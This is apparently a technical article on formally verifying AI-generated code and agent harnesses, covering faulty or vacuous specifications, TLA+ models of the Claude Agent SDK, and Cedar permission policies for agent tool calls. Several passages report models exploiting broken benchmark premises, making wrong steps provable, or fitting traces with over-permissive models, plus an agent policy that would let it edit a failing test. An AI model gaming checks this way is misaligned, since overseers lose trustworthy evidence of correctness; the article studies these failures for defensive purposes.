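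A proof about the compiled program covers mistakes in the implementation, which a proof about the protocol alone does not. Tamarin, the tool Philipp suggested, analyses only a formal model, which the real program may not follow. For example, even if the protocol is secure, a programmer might forget to delete an old key, and a thief who later stole the phone could use it to read earlier messages. A proof about the compiled program can show that the instructions that actually run have the security property, provided the specification covers what happens to old keys.

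The proof covers only part of Signal. The "harness" in EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) is a small test program that sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages between them. The theorem is about this program, not all of libsignal, the library the app relies on. It does not cover group chats or the rest of the app. For instance, an attacker who exploited a flaw in how the app handles images could read messages on the phone without breaking the verified encryption.

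The proof also assumes perfect cryptography, a standard simplification in the study of protocols. An attacker may intercept, alter and replay messages, but can't decrypt them or forge signatures without the key. This makes the proof manageable by replacing difficult arguments about probability and computing power with simple rules about who holds which key. If a mathematician or an AI model found a practical way to break one of Signal's ciphers, the theorem would still be valid, but the messages would no longer be private.

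## Audits of what generated specifications say

People reviewed the specification for the Signal proof, and Anthropic's theorems came from fuzz tests that library developers had written. When an agent also writes the specification, people may never check what the theorem requires, so a correct proof can establish nothing useful. In 2026, several research groups measured how often this happens.

### A sorting function that returns an empty list

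Suppose the developer at the bank asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and the agent writes this in Dafny:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line requires that no element of the result is larger than a later one. The function discards every number it receives and returns an empty list. An empty list meets this condition because it has no elements, so the proof is correct and Dafny accepts the program.

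The missing condition is that the output is a rearrangement of the input:

```
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records how often each value occurs but not their order. For the input [3, 1, 3], the result must now contain one 1 and two 3s, and the only sorted list that does is [1, 3, 3]. Together, the two conditions allow exactly one answer for every list of whole numbers.

Weaker additions would still allow wrong outputs. If the agent required only that the length stay the same, [0, 0, 0] would pass. If it also required the same values to appear, regardless of how many times each appears, [1, 1, 3] would pass.

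### Premises that no input can meet

A faulty precondition can also make a proof worthless. The theorem ∀x. P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x)) covers only inputs that meet the precondition P, so if no input meets P, the theorem is true for every program f and every postcondition Q.

This can happen through a small slip. Suppose a function needs a non-empty list in which each number is larger than the one before, and the agent writes:

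```
  requires |a| > 0
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i <= j < |a| ==> a[i] < a[j]
```

The second line should have `i < j`. As written, it includes the case where `i` and `j` are equal, so it requires each number to be smaller than itself. As with an overly strict contract in SPARK, the mistake would show up only if verified code called the function.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an error in CombiBench, a set of mathematics problems in Lean. One problem is about an endlessly repeating word whose shortest period is N. The Lean version required that no number smaller than N be a period, but did not exclude 0. Every word has period 0, because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so no word met the premises. A language model's proof exploited this error, and CombiBench has since corrected the problem.

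*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested how often language models introduce faults of this kind when they translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers took 12,784 steps from solutions that experts had marked as correct and altered each one to make it wrong. A faithful translation of a wrong step is a false statement, so no prover should be able to prove it.

One step involved a number x with 3ˣ = 5, and the altered version changed 45 to 51. Kimina, a model trained for this kind of translation, correctly declared x to be a real number when translating the original step, but declared it a natural number when translating the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, so the wrong claim became provable.

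All four specialised translation models often turned wrong steps into provable statements, and the model that handled correct steps best was among those that did this most. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 did it less. Cornish and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of training the specialised models to produce Lean statements that can be proved. Training a coding agent to satisfy a prover could plausibly have the same effect on the specifications it writes.

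*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* pointed out in 2009 that no program can detect every contradiction, because the general problem is undecidable, but partial checks exist. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes one that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and reruns the proof. If the proof still passes, it never depended on the conclusion, probably because the premises contradict each other. The project added this check after a reviewer found contradictory premises in a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. That theorem had passed an earlier check for faithfulness, which translated the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics. The new check can still miss a contradiction that the proof does not use.

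### Proofs without a specification

In *Verified but Vacuous* (November 2026), Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues identify three ways verified code generation can fail. The prover may reject the program, the proof may be unrelated to the specification, or the specification may not match what the user wanted. Most evaluations report only whether the prover accepted the program.

They illustrate the last two failures with a function that should return the largest number in a list. In one version, a separate file defines "largest" correctly, but the function's contract doesn't use the definition, so Dafny doesn't check the function against it. In the other, the contract uses the definition, but the definition requires only that the result isn't negative, so the function can return 0 for [5, 3, 7].

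To measure the missing connection, the researchers reproduced a 2025 method by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, in which a model writes Dafny code that is then converted to Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten answers to each of the 164 short programming exercises in HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the answers. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in the specification file.

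The 1.9% figure is probably too low, because a postcondition such as `ensures r == 2 * x` can be meaningful without referring to a separate definition. But at most 5.3% of the accepted programs had any proof about their results. For the rest, Dafny proved only basic facts, such as that the program finishes. Most of the programs were right, but the evidence for this came from HumanEval's tests, which 92.6% of all the answers passed.

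The method's prompt probably explains much of this. Its worked example had no postcondition and listed the expected results in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The result therefore shows that a high acceptance rate can mean little, but it doesn't measure how well Opus 4.7 can write specifications.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which rejects any program whose contract doesn't refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust rather than the specifications. Of the 1,316 verified programs that passed the hidden tests on the second set, only 535 passed a separate check of their specifications. A program can be correct even though its specification is faulty, which will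 matter when an agent later changes the program and relies on the proof to catch mistakes.

### Faulty specifications written by experts

CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 HumanEval problems in Lean. For each one, a model reads a description in English, writes a specification and proves it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. The model then writes a program and proves that it meets the reference. In the original evaluation, models completed one of the 161.

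Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the evaluation with newer agents and also examined the references. They found faults in 80 of the 161, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. In 48 cases the cause was a slip in writing Lean. The most common slip, in 15 problems, was writing "and" in place of "implies". For example, "if the list isn't empty, the result is its largest element" might become "the list isn't empty, and the result is its largest element". No program can satisfy the second version when the list is empty.

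Claude Code with Opus 4.6 wrote programs and proved them correct against 104 of the 161 reference specifications. Of those 104, 34 were faulty, so about a third of the proofs showed that a program met the wrong specification. Under CLEVER's full rules, which also require the proof of equivalence, Claude completed at most 59 tasks.

When Claude instead wrote its own specifications and proved its programs against them, it succeeded on 151 tasks with specifications that were valid readings of the description. That figure depends on Claude's own assessment of validity, although Sosso and colleagues inspected its arguments and found them sound. Four tasks were impossible because of faults elsewhere in the benchmark, and two of these depended on open conjectures, one about the Collatz sequence.

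### Writing a specification from a description or a program

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had agents write only the specifications for 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The evaluator turns each specification into a program and runs it on hidden examples of valid and invalid inputs and of correct and incorrect outputs. Many examples come from "hacks", inputs that contestants designed to break each other's solutions.

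Their simplest illustration is a function that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, and returns −1 if the number isn't there. A specification for it can go wrong in four ways:

| Fault | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition doesn't require a sorted list | It accepts [3, 2, 3] | The prover rejects a correct binary search, which needs a sorted list |
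| The precondition forbids repeated numbers | It rejects [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | The proof doesn't cover such lists |
| The postcondition doesn't allow −1 | It rejects the right answer for 24 in that list | The prover rejects a correct program |
| The postcondition doesn't require the first position | It accepts position 3 for 20, when the answer is 1 | The prover can accept a wrong program |

When a fault makes the prover reject a correct program, the agent loses time, but the rejection shows that something is wrong. With the other two faults, the proof appears to succeed, so the agent gets no warning.

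Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every example for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3 Codex did so for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%, while three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. The faulty specifications mostly omitted assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. The models could often solve the same problems as ordinary programming tasks. GPT-5.3 Codex, for example, wrote a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification.

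Language-model judges are a poor substitute for testing specifications on examples. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge 191 of its own specifications that had failed on a concrete example, and it approved 49 (26%).

The agents in Verus-SpecGym received a precise problem statement. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only a Python file containing a short description, a program and tests. From this file, the agents had to write a Lean version of the program, along with theorems and proofs. The researchers then compared the agents' theorems with those a person had chosen for the same program.

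Lean could process every file from Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. But their theorems matched the intended ones poorly, averaging 0.102 for Codex and 0.098 for Claude Code on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of the five systems reached 0.156. On average, Codex proved only 24% of the theorems it stated for a program, and Claude Code proved 11%.

Stanford's *VeriBench* page gives the example of a function that copies bytes into a destination and raises an error if they don't fit. The intended theorem is that if the copy succeeds, the source is no longer than the destination. A theorem that only restates what the function returns would miss the safety check that distinguishes this function from a vulnerable one.

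The scores around 0.1 are Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings of how closely the two sets of theorems agreed, not the fraction of theorems that were right. Miranda and colleagues checked a different language-model judge against human ratings and found only moderate agreement. The agents also had to guess which properties the person had chosen, so a useful theorem outside that set could score poorly. But a system that turns existing code into theorems on its own must also choose the properties, and these agents usually chose different ones from the experts.

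Success rates for generated specifications depend heavily on how they are scored. On the HumanEval problems in CLEVER, Claude wrote at least one valid specification for 98.8% of the tasks by the agent's own assessment, but it could prove a match with the reference for only 41.6%. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 28% for its best model on HumanEval. Its scoring method requires a language model to prove in Rocq that the specification accepts each correct output. Even for expert-written specifications, the best model completed these proofs for only 30% of the problems, so the low score mainly reflects how hard the proofs are.

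### Ways of testing a specification

Running a specification on known good and bad outputs takes little effort and catches many faults. For the sorting function, a developer could supply the input [3, 1, 3] with the correct output [1, 3, 3] and the incorrect output [ ]. The one-line specification accepts both, which shows that a condition is missing. Testing a single ordinary input also reveals an impossible precondition, because the precondition rejects that input.

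Evaluators need the bad outputs to catch specifications that are too weak. GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6% in Verus-SpecGym if the evaluator had used only valid inputs and correct outputs, compared with 57.8% on the full set. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) used deliberately wrong outputs to test the specifications in their benchmark of 1,006 problems. They found 60 that were too weak, even though experts had already reviewed them. One, for a function that returns the first and last positions of a number in a list, accepted the impossible positions −9 and −8.

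Examples reveal only the faults they trigger, and some specifications can't run as programs. Xie and colleagues could convert 85% of their postconditions into programs and had to review the rest by hand. Someone must also know the right output for each example, and an agent that writes its own examples may repeat its mistake in them, as the FrodoKEM encoder illustrated.

Another method is to have two people or agents write specifications independently and then prove them equivalent. This covers all inputs and can reveal a condition that only one of them remembered. It doesn't catch a misunderstanding that both share. The exact form of the theorem matters as well. CLEVER uses this one, where P and Q are the two specifications and f is any program:

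∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ⇔ (∀x. Q(f, x))

If no program can meet either of the specifications P and Q, both sides of the equivalence are false for every program f, and the theorem holds even if P and Q have nothing else in common. Claude proved two such worthless equivalences during the audit. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications separately at each input, or requiring a working program that meets each one.

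A failed equivalence proof doesn't always mean that a specification is wrong. In 13 CLEVER tasks, the reference and the agent's specification were both reasonable readings of an ambiguous description. They most often differed on which inputs count as valid. Asking for more versions helped little. Claude wrote 290 alternative specifications for 105 tasks, and only 15 matched the reference. In everyday development, a disagreement between reasonable readings is useful because it identifies a question for the developer to answer.

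Banning proof-bypass constructs would not stop the function that returns an empty list, because the function contains none of them and its proof is valid. Verus has a `--no-cheating` option that forbids `assume` and similar commands. A ban in Dafny would also have to cover `{:axiom}` and `{:verify false}`.

Human review is the only one of these methods that can draw on what the developer wants but hasn't written down. It works best when the specification is short. A developer can read the two conditions for sorting in a minute and ask whether anything is missing, which is much easier than reviewing a long program and its proof. However, people can also miss errors in specifications. People wrote the 80 faulty references in CLEVER, and experts had approved the 60 weak specifications in VeriContest.

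Automatic checks therefore supplement human review. In the Vero benchmark, agents can report a faulty specification by proving that no program could meet it. Ye and colleagues also had people review every specification, because a specification that a program can meet may still be wrong or incomplete. A sensible order is to test the specification on examples first, including wrong outputs, and then have a person read it with the results at hand.

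### Why no checker can confirm an intention

A proof checker compares a proof with a theorem, and the other automatic methods compare a specification with examples, another specification or a description. All of these methods compare written material, but developers usually don't write down everything they want.

Suppose two developers each ask an agent to sort a list of customers by balance. One needs customers with equal balances to stay in their original order, and the other doesn't care, but neither mentions it. The agent gives both the same specification, which requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input with the balances in order. This is enough for the second developer but too weak for the first. A checker that receives only the request and the specification gets the same material in both cases, so if it always gives the same verdict on the same material, it must be wrong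 for one of the developers.

A more capable model could guess which order people usually prefer, or ask the first developer. If the developer answers, the agent can add a condition about equal balances, and a prover can then check that the code meets it for every input. But the information has to come from the developer, and there may be other requirements that neither the developer nor the agent has mentioned.

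The same limit applies when a language model translates an agent's safety rules from plain language. Conformance is easier to test because people can run the real code and compare its behaviour with the formal model.

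## The Claude Agent SDK modelled in TLA+ and Lean

A good specification and a correct proof of the transfer function do not rule out faults in the harness that runs the agent. In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, described on X how Claude Opus 5.5 had found such faults in the Claude Agent SDK. The SDK is a library for building agents with the same loop and tools as Claude Code.

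Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, report that Cherny had Opus formalise the code in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests (proposed code changes) that fixed bugs and race conditions, faults that appear only when events happen in an unlucky order. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2026), in *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?*, add that Opus modelled parts of the SDK and that the post drew about a million views.

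Neither account mentions published formal models, lists the properties Opus checked, or links to the pull requests. Without these, outsiders can't judge how serious the bugs were, or how many Opus found through a failed check rather than by reading the code. Neither account reports a proof that the SDK as a whole is correct.

Pi's *agent-formal-verify*, a third-party add-on for coding agents, implements the method Cherny promoted and shows how the work might be divided between TLA+ and Lean. The agent uses TLA+ where events can happen in different orders, such as when a program shuts down, and Lean for arithmetic and sequential code. When a check fails, the agent finds the source lines responsible and tries to reproduce the bug in the real program.

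### A cancellation that arrives with the result

In TLA+, a state gives each variable a value, and an action is a single step from one state to the next. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach.

Suppose the developer presses Escape just as the bank's agent finishes running the project's tests. The harness should give the language model one answer for this tool call, either the test results or a note that the user cancelled. If the language model's record contained both, it could treat a cancelled action as a successful one.

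When a result arrives, this hypothetical harness checks that the call is still running, saves the output to disk and then adds the result to the record. Saving takes a moment, and the harness can react to the Escape key in the meantime. In TLA+:

```
EXTENDS Sequences
VARIABLES status, handler, record

Init ==
  status = "running" /\ handler = "waiting" /\ record = << >>

Check ==                        \* the result arrives
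  /\ handler = "waiting"
  /\ handler' = IF status = "running" THEN "saving" ELSE "finished"
  /\ UNCHANGED <<status, record>>

Write ==                        \* the output is now on disk
  /\ handler = "saving"
  /\ record' = Append(record, "result")
  /\ status' = "over"
  /\ handler' = "finished"

Cancel ==                       \* the developer presses Escape
  /\ status = "running"
  /\ record' = Append(record, "cancelled")
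  /\ status' = "over"
  /\ UNCHANGED handler

Next == Check \/ Write \/ Cancel

AtMostOneAnswer == Len(record) <= 1
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and a prime marks a variable's value after the step. `Write`, for instance, can happen only while the handler is saving, and it adds "result" to the record. The events can happen in three orders:

| Order | What happens | Final record |
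|---|---|---|
| Check, Write, Cancel | The call is over when the developer presses Escape, so the harness ignores the key | result |
| Cancel, Check | The call is over when the result arrives, so the harness discards the result | cancelled |
| Check, Cancel, Write | The harness adds the result without noticing that the developer has cancelled | cancelled, result |

The last order breaks the invariant. TLC finds it by starting from the initial state, taking every possible action, and repeating this from each new state until no new ones appear. This example has seven reachable states, one of which has two entries in the record. TLC prints the steps that lead to it: Check, Cancel, Write. (TLC normally treats a run that stops as an error, so the user has to tell it that this one is meant to stop.) A tester would have to press Escape during the few milliseconds of saving to see the same bug.

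The repair is to look at the status again at the moment of writing:

```
Write ==
  /\ handler = "saving"
  /\ handler' = "finished"
  /\ IF status = "running"
     THEN record' = Append(record, "result") /\ status' = "over"
     ELSE UNCHANGED <<status, record>>
```

The model now has six reachable states, and none has more than one answer. The real code must follow the same rule, so nothing may interrupt the harness between rechecking the status and changing the record.

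A harness that never recorded any answer would also satisfy `AtMostOneAnswer`. An invariant is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. To require that an answer eventually appears, the developer needs a liveness property, such as `<>(Len(record) = 1)`, where `<>` means "eventually". Mészáros and colleagues show why both kinds of property matter with a model of three computers that elect a leader. After they add a typo that stops anything from happening, TLC still confirms that there are never two leaders.

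TLC searched only a single tool call here. Ten independent calls like it would have 6¹⁰ combined states, or about 60 million. The leader election grows from 38 states with three computers to more than a million with nine. A proof avoids this growth, but someone has to find the proof, whereas TLC runs automatically once it has the formal model.

### Properties that TLA+ cannot express

Cherny's post led some people to hope that formal methods would solve the problems of agent-written software for good. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) calls this nonsense, although he has taught and promoted TLA+ for years. He argues that TLA+ can check a property only if each run of the system, considered alone, either satisfies or breaks it, and that many useful properties don't have this form.

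A developer might want to know that the user can stop the agent from any state. This is a claim about what could happen next, even in runs where the user never tries, but TLA+ properties only describe what does happen in every run. Security properties often compare two runs. If the contents of a password file must not influence what the agent sends to the internet, a violation is a pair of runs that differ only in the password but send different data, and neither run looks wrong by itself. Statistical requirements, such as that 95% of cancellations finish within a time limit, depend on many runs at once. TLA+ also has no built-in notion of real time, so it can express "the tool eventually stops" but not "the tool stops within two seconds".

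Some of these limits have workarounds. The formal model can store its history in an extra variable, so the developer can check that "undo" after "delete" restores the original file. For the password example, the model can describe two copies of the harness running side by side and compare their output. No workaround helps if the developer can't state the requirement as a formula.

### Claude's reading of the code

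TLC can search every state of a formal model and still miss a bug if the formal model differs from the code. Suppose Claude had modelled the harness's check and write as a single step, an easy mistake if the slow save is hidden inside another function. The formal model would then allow only two orders of events, both safe. TLC would report no errors, and the race condition would remain in the harness.

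A failed check is easier to trust than a successful one because someone can force the same order of events in the real harness and see whether two answers appear. If they do, the bug is real, and if they don't, the false alarm has only wasted some time. All 16 of the Agent SDK fixes could therefore be good even if the formal models were inaccurate, but a successful check means little until someone has compared the formal model with the code.

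The gap between TLA+ and code long discouraged engineers from using it. Metadata's *TLA+'s sudden rise to stardom* (2026), by a researcher who runs TLA+ workshops, describes it as a tool of last resort that engineers picked up for one very hard problem and then put aside for a year or two. They mainly used it to find mistakes in a design before writing the code. Language models have greatly reduced the effort of using TLA+, and it rose from 208th to 89th place in GitHub's language rankings within a year. The models have also encouraged people to start from existing code, as Cherny did, which makes the accuracy of the formal model more important.

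Tolmach and Klaus make this their main criticism. They describe a formal model written this way as "Claude's interpretation of the implementation", which might leave out an error path or assume that a callback (a function the program calls when an event occurs) is never called again before it finishes. They also warn about theorems that are true but useless, a problem that audits of generated specifications have confirmed. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells verification, so it benefits if customers believe that a few prompts aren't enough. But their criticism is correct, and they accept that Cherny's bugs are real and call the result good news.

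### How accurate the formal models are

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures this accuracy. A language model receives the source code of one of eleven systems, ranging from a simple operating-system lock to distributed databases, and writes a TLA+ model of it. The benchmark then tests whether the TLA+ model has valid syntax, runs in TLC, conforms to the real system, and satisfies the invariants that the system should have.

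In results from May 2026, leading language models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants, according to SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+*. To measure conformance, the researchers record real runs and split them into single steps, each with a starting state, an action and an ending state. TLC then checks whether the same action in the TLA+ model can lead from the starting state to the ending state.

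The idea for the benchmark came from an experiment with etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines and uses a protocol called Raft to keep them in agreement. The TLA+ model Claude wrote for etcd's Raft code was the one from the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed the syntax check, ran in TLC and looked polished, but had very little to do with the details of etcd.

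Other errors are smaller, such as one in Claude Sonnet's TLA+ model of the ZooKeeper coordination system. When a ZooKeeper server receives an election message from a newer round, it updates its own round number and then processes the message. The TLA+ model rejected such messages, so it left out states that occur in every election. Omissions like this are the most dangerous errors for anyone who wants to rule out bugs, because the TLC model checker can't find a bug in a state that the TLA+ model never reaches. Extra states usually cause false alarms, which trying to reproduce the reported bug will expose.

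The 46% figure is a poor estimate of Opus 5.5's accuracy on the Agent SDK. The benchmark's scores are for language models without an agent's tools, and its developers report that their own agent, Specula, achieves full conformance and invariant scores on the same tasks. Metadata's *SysMoBench* (2026) also criticises the benchmark for relying heavily on protocols like Raft, which have well-known TLA+ models to copy. Agent harnesses have no well-known model of this kind.

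Conformance also appears to fall as the code gets larger. In the original 2025 results, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100% for conformance on a 213-line lock and 7.69% on etcd's 2,159-line Raft code. This is a reason to model a small part of the harness at a time.

### Comparison with recorded runs

Developers can test conformance on their own systems in much the same way, using trace validation. They add logging to the code, run the program and have TLC check whether the formal model allows each recorded run. If Claude had modelled the check and the write in the cancellation example as a single step, a log that recorded them as two steps would reveal the mistake even in a run without a cancellation. A log of the final record alone would reveal it only if the developer happened to press Escape at the wrong moment.

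The method can't check code that the recorded runs never reach. SIGOPS gives the example of a lock operation the researchers had no recorded steps for. An agent can also cheat by making the formal model too permissive. For example, if a machine in the model may vote for any candidate at any time, every recorded election will fit.

Specula counters this by combining trace validation with model checking. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) explain in *Specula* that a recorded run that doesn't fit the formal model shows that the model leaves out real behaviour, while a broken invariant can show that it allows behaviour the real system doesn't. For example, when modelling the storage system Kudu, the agent made a recorded run fit by letting a machine overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived. TLC then found that a delayed message could erase a committed entry in the model, so the agent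 changed the model to let the machine overwrite entries only when they conflict.

Cheng and colleagues used Specula on 48 open-source systems and found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. They reproduced all 249 in the real code and reported 89 to the developers, who confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Model checking revealed 200 of the bugs, and the agents noticed the other 49 while reading and modelling the code. The agents may also have found bugs in the Agent SDK this way. In the evaluation, a complete run took 1.4 to 9.9 hours, whereas the researchers' earlier TLA+ specifications of comparable systems had taken months.

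Specula looks for bugs, whereas Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (November 2026) describes an attempt to prove that none remain in the designs of two Raft libraries, etcd's and HashiCorp's. Claude Fable 5.2 derived the TLA+ models from the code. The team then alternated between model checking, recorded test runs and attempts at a proof, each of which exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the models. They continued until they had a proof and every test run conformed to the models.

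The proofs cover Raft's central safety properties, such as the rule that two machines never apply different commands at the same position in the log. They apply to the libraries with the team's fixes included, and only to the features in the formal models. People chose those features and reviewed the safety properties. Antithesis has published the results, so outsiders can examine the kind of detail that accounts of the Agent SDK work leave out. Antithesis sells the testing service that produced the recorded runs, and Wayne is one of the post's two authors.

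This is much stronger evidence than a formal model that nobody has compared with the code. Still, the proof is about the formal model, whose match with the code has been tested but not proved. The proofs about compiled programs by Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't have this gap, but they cover only single-threaded programs, not distributed systems like these.

### Translation by a fixed tool

Tolmach and Klaus would prefer to have a conventional program translate the code into a formal model, using a precise definition of the programming language. Developers can test such a translator thoroughly or even prove it correct, as Leroy did for CompCert. If they find an error in one of its rules, a single fix corrects it for every program, whereas a language model may make a different mistake each time.

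One such tool, Aeneas, translates Rust into Lean. According to Lean (2026), the Google team behind zerocopy, a Rust library, is using Aeneas to build a system in which developers write Lean specifications in Rust comments. For some Rust functions, the agent-formal-verify add-on needs no separate formal model because it uses Kani, which checks the production code directly as long as inputs and loops have a fixed maximum size. Aeneas and Kani both work on Rust, so neither helps directly with the Agent SDK, which is available in Python and TypeScript.

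Differential fuzzing would take less work. It compares the outputs of two programs on random inputs, so it works only when the formal model can run as a program. Anthropic and Theorem used this kind of comparison for their Python interpreter.

A formal model of the cancellation problem should leave out how the harness saves a file and keep only the order of events, because unnecessary details multiply the number of states. For concurrent designs, Tolmach and Klaus therefore accept an abstract model rather than an exact translation of the code, as long as someone also shows that the model covers the code's relevant behaviour.

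Adding a prover doesn't remove the need for this link. Metadata's *TLA-Verus* (2026) discusses a project in which agents translated TLA+ specifications into Verus and proved properties of the translations. The proofs are valid, but nothing shows that a translation means the same as the original, and the project produces no running Rust code.

A model also has to keep matching the code as the code changes. Antithesis reports that the etcd project's own TLA+ model, which was designed for trace validation, is out of date. Agent harnesses change often, so agent-formal-verify starts by reading the source changes since the last check and rerunning the old checks. For some components, developers can avoid this problem by proving properties of the source that runs instead of a separate model.

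## Cedar: a permission engine with proved rules of decision

Much of a harness changes often, but the part that decides whether to allow an action can be small and stable, and so easier to verify. Cedar is an open-source language for writing permission rules and a policy engine that applies them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed it for ordinary applications, such as a to-do app whose users share lists, and now also uses it to control the tool calls of AI agents.

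### Two policies and three requests

A Cedar request names a principal (who wants to act), an action and a resource (what the action affects). It also carries a context, which holds details such as the time or the arguments of a tool call. Each policy either permits or forbids the requests that match it. The developer at the bank could write these two:

```
// Policy 1: the agent may work on files in the project folder
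permit (
  principal == Agent::"bank-agent",
  action in [Action::"read", Action::"write", Action::"delete"],
  resource in Folder::"bank"
);

// Policy 2: nobody may change or delete the tests
forbid (
  principal,
  action in [Action::"write", Action::"delete"],
  resource in Folder::"bank/tests"
);
```

The engine also needs to know which folder each file is in. The harness supplies this information, and `in` works at any depth, so a file in the tests folder is also in the bank folder. Suppose the agent makes three requests:

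| Request | Policy 1 (permit) | Policy 2 (forbid) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete `bank/old_transfer.py` | Matches | Doesn't match | Allow |
| Delete `bank/tests/transfer_test.py` | Matches | Matches | Deny |
| Delete `photos/cat.jpg` | Doesn't match | Doesn't match | Deny |

Neither policy mentions photographs, and Cedar denies any request that no policy permits. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, contrast such policies with permission checks written into an application's code, where a programmer can easily leave out a "not" and an auditor has to read the program to find out who can do what.

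Cedar's decision is only as good as the information the harness gives it. If the harness uses the text of a path instead of its real location, Cedar can allow the agent to delete the photographs.

A policy can also fail during evaluation, for example because it refers to a misspelled attribute, and Cedar then ignores it. Ignoring a permit policy is safe, but ignoring a forbid policy can allow an action it was meant to stop. Cedar's validator can catch such mistakes in advance by checking the policies against a schema, which lists the kinds of principal and resource, their attributes and the actions that apply to them.

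### A model in Lean and a product in Rust

Cedar's rule for deciding a request r fits on one line:

allow(r) ⇔ (some permit policy matches r) ∧ (no forbid policy matches r)

In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe writing a formal model of the engine in Lean and proving that a matching forbid policy always overrides any permit policy and that nothing is allowed without a matching permit. They also proved that the order of the policies makes no difference, that the engine always finishes, and that it can skip policies irrelevant to a request without changing the decision.

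The theorems about decisions were fairly easy to prove because the model's decision procedure is only a few lines long. It allows a request only if the list of matching forbid policies is empty, so a single matching forbid policy is enough to deny the request. The hardest theorem to prove was that a policy accepted by the validator never causes a type error. The validator accounts for 4,686 of the 5,714 lines of proof. The model and proofs took six months, according to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*.

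Customers run a separate program, about 15,700 lines of Rust, rather than the Lean model. Disselkoen and colleagues found the model faster in their tests, with a median of 6 microseconds per decision compared with 10 for the Rust version. But they didn't ship it because few programmers know Lean, the language lacks many useful libraries, and its compiler produces C code that is hard to debug. They also considered proving the Rust code correct directly, but judged that the tools available in 2024 weren't good enough.

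Instead, they use differential fuzzing to compare the two versions on millions of random policies, resources and requests. The test program usually generates a schema first, then resources that fit it, and then policies and requests about those resources. If it generated these separately, most policies would refer to things that don't exist, and the tests would mainly exercise the error handling. Each kind of test runs for six hours a day.

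Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, all in the validator. Random testing found another 21. Ten of these were disagreements between the Lean and Rust versions. Sometimes the error was in the Lean version, which in one case rejected a valid way of writing an internet address. The other 11 came from testing the Rust code alone, for example by checking that printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy.

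The two methods caught different mistakes. One bug found through the proofs made the validator run forever, but only on inputs so rare that the random tests never produced one. Testing can cover the code that reads policy files, which has no Lean model. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that the random tests missed, all since fixed. One was in the Rust version of `in`, the operator both of the bank's policies depend on.

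So the theorem that a forbid always overrides a permit is proved for the Lean model, and the evidence that the Rust engine follows this rule comes from testing. Anthropic's work on the Agent SDK had a similar gap between model and code, but Cedar's is easier to test. The engine's answer depends only on the request, the policies and the data about resources, so a test can compare the model and the engine without reproducing a particular order of events.

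### Proving that a change grants nothing new

The engine's theorems hold for any set of policies, including foolish ones. To check a particular set, developers can use a solver.

Suppose the developer wants to limit the agent to small edits. The harness can pass `context.lines`, the number of lines a call would change, and the developer considers two ways of using it:

```
// Version A: add this condition to Policy 1, the permit
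when { context.lines <= 20 }

// Version B: add this condition to Policy 2, the forbid
when { context.lines > 20 }
```

Let P mean that a request matches the original Policy 1, F that it matches the original Policy 2, and L that it changes more than 20 lines. The three sets of policies allow these requests:

Old: P ∧ ¬F

Version A: P ∧ ¬L ∧ ¬F

Version B: P ∧ ¬(F ∧ L)

The solver looks for a request that the new policies allow and the old ones deny. For Version A there is none, because every request that satisfies Version A's formula also satisfies the old one, which proves that the change grants nothing new. For Version B, the formula simplifies to P ∧ F ∧ ¬L, and the solver returns an example, such as a five-line edit to `transfer_test.py`. The extra condition weakened the ban, so the agent could now alter a failing test.

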